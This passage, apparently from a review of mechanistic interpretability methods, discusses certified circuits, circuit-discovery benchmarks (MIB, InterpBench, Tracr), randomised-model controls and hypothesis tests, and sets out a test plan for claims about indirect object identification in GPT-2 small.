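Replacing an example has no effect on runs that delete it, so one replacement can change the share of runs that include a component by at most $1-p$, and $r$ replacements can change it by at most $1-p^r$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which this bound keeps a component above the threshold from falling below one half.

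This bound guarantees slightly less than Anani and colleagues suggest when they describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged. With $r = 1$, a component's share could fall from 95% to 55%. Most runs would still include it, but an analyst who applied the 95% rule again might abstain. A component on which the method had abstained could also enter the circuit after a change in the data.

Certified circuits were often smaller than ordinary ones and no less accurate. In GPT-2 small, the certified IOI circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, while an ordinary one needed 30%. In an image model's circuit for digital watches, the method dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists.

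Anani and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies only to a particular data set and type of change. It doesn't cover a change of metric or ablation method. In Mahale's study, fixing the sample of prompts barely reduced the disagreement, so certifying against changes in the examples would probably not make those statements fit to file.

Keeping only the edges that nearly every run selects could also remove something the model needs. If two edges do the same job and each run picks one at random, both appear in about half the runs, and the method abstains on both. Certified circuits kept their accuracy in these tests. For the copying circuits in the largest Pythia model, however, the edges common to all five conditions were only about 12% accurate, while those found in at least three conditions did almost as well as the full circuit.

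### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the model. Wu and colleagues defend distributed alignment search partly on these grounds.

Finding one circuit is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to change a model's answer needs only one place where an intervention works reliably, even if others exist. But someone who wants to remove an ability has to deal with every circuit that can produce it, because disabling one may leave the others working. An auditor needs analysts to reach compatible conclusions, but doesn't need the circuit to be unique.

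Analysts could also describe what a set of equivalent circuits has in common. Such a description would be more stable than a list of edges from one run. In the copying task, the circuits from all five conditions shared most of the standard mechanism of previous token heads and induction heads. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attended to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

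Such a description is informative only if "equivalent" means more than producing the same outputs. Otherwise, we could say only that the 85 circuits in the XOR network compute XOR. A stricter definition could require the circuits to respond the same way to a stated set of interventions.

Some sciences have more than one account of the same facts. Méloux and colleagues cite classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The first describes a system by its positions and velocities, the second by its positions and momenta, and both predict the same motion. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can or should always single out one theory.

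For ordinary mechanical systems, physicists can translate exactly between the two formulations, so choosing one loses nothing. Two autoencoders that divide the same space differently may be related in a similar way. But OR and AND are not translations of each other, because for the neuron with activations of 0, 0.5 and 1, they give different values whenever exactly one input is 1.

An analyst could investigate that disagreement by setting the neuron to values between 0 and 1 and watching how the later layers respond. If 0, 0.5 and 1 all have different effects, the neuron represents how many of its inputs are on, and OR and AND are both inadequate simplifications of that count. The ambiguity would then come from requiring every neuron to be a logic gate.

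## Testing a new method against existing ones

Suppose a team claims that its new method gives a deterministic, complete account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. To make the claim testable, the team has to define its terms. *Deterministic* could mean that the program returns the same account every time, and that the account gives a definite logit difference for each sentence, not a probability. *Complete* could mean that the account covers every sentence in a stated domain, including longer passages in which both names occur twice, and every head or MLP whose removal changes the logit difference by more than 0.5. *Account* could mean that its predictions are right to within 0.5, both in ordinary runs and under interventions on intermediate steps. The team should also set a maximum length for the account, since otherwise an exact replay of GPT-2 small would qualify.

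The obvious check is to compare the account with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues published. Researchers often score new methods this way. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, treats published circuits as correct and counts how many of their components a method finds and how many others it adds. Its method did better than older ones on IOI, but on completing dates it did worse than Conmy and colleagues' search.

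If a new method and an existing one have different weaknesses, their agreement is evidence that the result is correct, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But circuit searches tend to share weaknesses. Many of them estimate the effect of changing one component at a time, so they can all miss a pair of components that compensate for each other.

The published circuit may also be wrong. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) could remove about 20% of its edges without making it less faithful. A method that found only the remaining 80% would score lower for leaving out edges that do nothing. Two good circuits can also have few edges in common, so a poor match isn't strong evidence against a method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, reports overlap separately from measures of behaviour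 because the two can give different results.

### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can test a method without relying on earlier findings by using a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a program written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights.

A method that does well on compiled transformers may still fail on ordinary ones, because compiled transformers are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights and activations are zero. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to translate the weights of compiled transformers back into code. It reproduced the original program exactly in more than 30% of cases, and more than 70% of its programs behaved identically to the original.

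In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to contain a known circuit. They assigned each step of an algorithm to some part of a new transformer. During training, they ran matching interchange interventions on the algorithm and the transformer, and penalised the transformer if the outputs differed. They also intervened on parts with no assigned step, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answer.

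One of the 86 models in the collection contains a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head. Each of these heads is assigned to a whole layer of the trained model, so the model can't be used to test whether a method picks the right head within a layer.

On 16 of the other models, Conmy and colleagues' search clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, but Gupta and colleagues suspect that the way the models were trained made the gradients it relies on unusually small. A bad score can therefore reflect the test model rather than the method.

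The planted circuits aren't a perfect ground truth either, because zero-ablating components outside them affects the output. The training only stops these components from varying in ways that affect the output, so they can still supply a constant that the rest of the model depends on.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any token, which pushes neurons to specialise. When another language model used short descriptions of the neurons to predict which passages activate them, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of an ordinary transformer with similar prediction error. Guessing would give 50%.

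They then looked for small sets of neurons that keep at least 95% of the probability the model gives to its predicted word when all other neurons are zero. They found such a set of at most 50 neurons for 15 of 16 prompts, with a median size of 12. Four of them show how much the circuits vary:

| Predicted word | Neurons | Share of probability with only these neurons | Share of probability without them |
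|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| door | 49 | 0.952 | 0.016 |

Korznikov and colleagues call the last column completeness, with 0 as the ideal. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model predicts it almost as well without them, so other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction.

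The researchers know what the neurons are, but they found these circuits by ablation rather than planting them, so a new method that picks different neurons might be better.

The model is a more reliable test of learned features because each MLP's output is exactly a sum of known neuron vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving both methods the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They found that a method can reproduce activations well with the wrong features. The autoencoder reconstructed the output with a normalised error of only 0.038, but the cosine similarity between a true neuron vector and the closest learned feature averaged 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.709.

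### A common benchmark

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on ordinary language models, including GPT-2 small and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its main tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Developers submit their results, and the organisers score them on private prompts. For IOI, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

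In the circuit track, a method typically ranks a model's edges. The organisers keep the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model, and combine the faithfulness scores into CPR and CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random rankings had a CMD of 0.75, while five methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 (0 is perfect). On this task, the benchmark can therefore be used to identify a bad method but hardly to distinguish between good ones.

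CMD can also penalise a sound account. Including a head counts as including all its outgoing edges, so methods that select whole components appear to use more edges than they need, and they scored 0.27 to 0.38. CMD also covers circuits that may be much too small to be complete, so an account that is exactly right at its own size could get a bad score because fragments of it don't work alone.

A method can get a nearly perfect faithfulness score in one model and still fail to find the right edges in another. MIB includes one model with a planted IOI circuit, where a method's score is the chance that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. Measuring the effect of each edge exactly gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small but scored only 0.28 on the planted circuit, compared with 0.44 for random rankings and 0.81 for the best method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that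 the exact method did poorly because they could run it on only a few prompts and because it measures each edge separately.

Later entries have improved some scores, but none is clearly the best. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, combining several rankings gave the strongest CPR, while a method that dropped edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of established gradient methods. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with MAttr, which had the highest CPR for faithfulness and the worst CMD. Most of MAttr's CPR lead came from overshoot, so CMD is more relevant to a claim of completeness.

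The other track tests whether a method can locate a given variable. Developers submit a location and a mapping, and the organisers run interchange interventions. For IOI, the variables are the position and name signals in the S-inhibition heads, and the score is the mean squared error of the predicted logit difference. Distributed alignment search did best, with 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. An error of 2.20 means that predictions typically miss by about 1.5 logits, which is large compared with both the average gap of about 3.56 between the names and the limit of 0.5 set in the imagined account.

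In the shared task, non-linear mappings raised the average accuracy for the variable "which continent is this city on?" in Llama from 75% to 83%. The organisers warn that such flexible mappings could find variables the model doesn't have. This track also leaves out every prompt the model gets wrong, so it can't test whether an account explains the model's mistakes.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

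In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in some places in the salmon's brain significantly predicted the emotional content. A scan covers thousands of places, and if an analyst tests each one at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, some will come out significant by chance.

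*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its weights replaced by random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and compared its activations with each review's sentiment, positive or negative. Some activation components correlated significantly with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

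A standard correction should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. It probably succeeds because a network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so the probe can learn which activations go with "terrible" even though the network has never learned to use that information.

Other methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers and exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations of random toy networks. Sutter and colleagues also found perfect alignments with untrained Pythia models.

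The remedy is to run the whole method on randomised copies of the model. If $k$ of $B$ copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

so 20 copies are enough to get below 5%, provided that none of them does as well. The choice of copy matters. Full randomisation tests whether the result needs training at all, while randomising a single block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. A partly trained model is often a harder comparison than either.

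An untrained GPT-2 small has not learned to predict "Mary" over "John", so there is no IOI behaviour to explain. A method could still accurately describe how the network computes its logits, but it fails if it reports that the network finds the repeated name and suppresses it. Analysts should compare raw logit differences here, because the usual faithfulness formula divides by the gap between the model's score and the baseline's, which is close to zero.

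This control is only a minimum standard. A method can pass it and still return one of several explanations that fit the trained model equally well.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. The *equivalence* test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the circuit passes unless there is good evidence against

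$$\left|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, the circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The *independence* test knocks out the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. If they are, the circuit has missed something relevant to the task. The *minimality* test removes one circuit edge at a time and compares the effect with that of removing an edge from a random path the analyst has added to the circuit. An edge is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing one from a random path.

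They applied the tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing function documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing dates, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

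Shi and colleagues also devised easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size. The circuit is therefore not an arbitrary part of the model, even though it falls short of the ideals.

The damage test is flawed, however, because knocking out the IOI circuit did more harm than knocking out the entire model when the replacement values came from altered sentences. This did not happen with zero ablation, which is another sign that such scores depend on the replacement values.

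The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is 3 logits too high on half the sentences and 3 too low on the rest would pass, while one that is 0.01 too low on every sentence would fail. A pass means only that the data didn't rule out the ideal, so a circuit is more likely to pass if the analyst tests few inputs. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real departures from the ideal.

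### Predictions made in advance

An analyst who has already seen the results can usually find settings under which an explanation looks good. Mahale's 15,840 combinations for IOI show how much choice there is. After many published findings failed to replicate, psychologists and social scientists began registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interpretability researchers do the same.

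A registered prediction is useful only if it follows from the explanation and rival explanations predict something else. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to propose six principles for getting from experimental results to a mechanism:

- **P0.** What researchers see depends on how they measure it.
- **P1.** The choice of unit, such as a neuron, head or circuit, is itself a hypothesis to test.
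- **P2.** Information can be present in a network without the computation using it.
- **P3.** Showing that a component matters does not show what it does.
- **P4.** Knowing what each component does does not show how the components depend on one another.
- **P5.** Researchers should check which parts of an explanation hold across conditions, and then reconsider the choice of unit.

P3 matters most for registered predictions. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state what operation a component performs, then work out where and when the effect of disturbing it should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

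The example for P3 comes from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect overstates what the region does. Ablating an attention head can instead understate what the head does, because backup heads may compensate for its loss.

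The example given for P4 is an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover in time. Either side could hold the plan and restore the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have shown. The name movers and their backups need the same kind of paired experiment.

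An IOI prediction could use Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition heads. If an analyst inverts the position signal and leaves the name signal alone, the formula gives

$$-2.31 + 0.99 = -1.32$$

so the model should switch from "Mary" to "John". If the heads passed on only the name, "Mary" should still win. An analyst could publish both predictions, along with the replacement values and sentence templates, and then run the experiment on templates that nobody has used before.

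### A test plan for the IOI claim

New sentences are a good test only if simple rules fail on them. On the original templates, the rule "the model always prefers the indirect object" is right 99.3% of the time, so an account could predict the model's preference almost perfectly without describing any mechanism. In the passages with an extra sentence about Mary, the model prefers the wrong name 23.4% of the time. Given 1,000 such passages, a deterministic account should predict which 230 or so the model will get wrong.

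The direct tests of the claim, and the words they could refute, are these:

| Test on GPT-2 small | Failing result | Word refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program twice with the same prompts, settings and machine | Two different accounts | Deterministic |
| Predict new passages | Only a rate, such as "wrong 23% of the time" | Deterministic |
| Predict new passages | No answer for some of them | Complete |
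| Predict new passages | A logit difference that is off by more than 0.5 | Account |
| Disable a component that the account doesn't mention | The logit difference changes by more than 0.5 | Complete |
| Invert the position signal | The result differs from the prediction by more than 0.5 | Account |
| Knock out everything in the account | What remains still tracks the full model | Complete, probably |

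The last row includes the word "probably" because the two sets of scores could be related for a minor reason. For example, the full model and what remains of it might both slightly favour common names. The developers promised only that they would include components with an effect above 0.5, so a weak relationship would not contradict their promise.

Testing components one at a time is not enough, because of the backup heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which makes 12,090 pairs. A computer can test every pair, but there are soon too many larger groups to test them all. The method's developers also have to say beforehand which replacement values count. Otherwise, they could blame any failure on the ablation.

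An account can fail in several other ways and still be deterministic, complete and faithful. If it shares few heads with the published circuit, either could be wrong. If it fails the minimality test, it contains unnecessary parts, but a complete account may contain them. If it fails the equivalence test because it is slightly too low on most sentences, it can still be within the promised 0.5. A poor CMD may come from fragments of the circuit that the developers never claimed would work alone.

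Failures on other networks are more serious than these, although they don't refute the claim about GPT-2 small either. If the method misses the S-inhibition step in the planted IOI model, or finds a name mover in an untrained network, we can't believe its account of GPT-2 small just because the method produced it. The evidence would have to come from the direct tests.

An account that passes every test could still be wrong on untested sentences. If it predicts 3,000 randomly chosen new passages without an error, analysts can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 0.1% of passages of that kind. Ruling out all failures would take a proof, and nobody has one for IOI in GPT-2 small.
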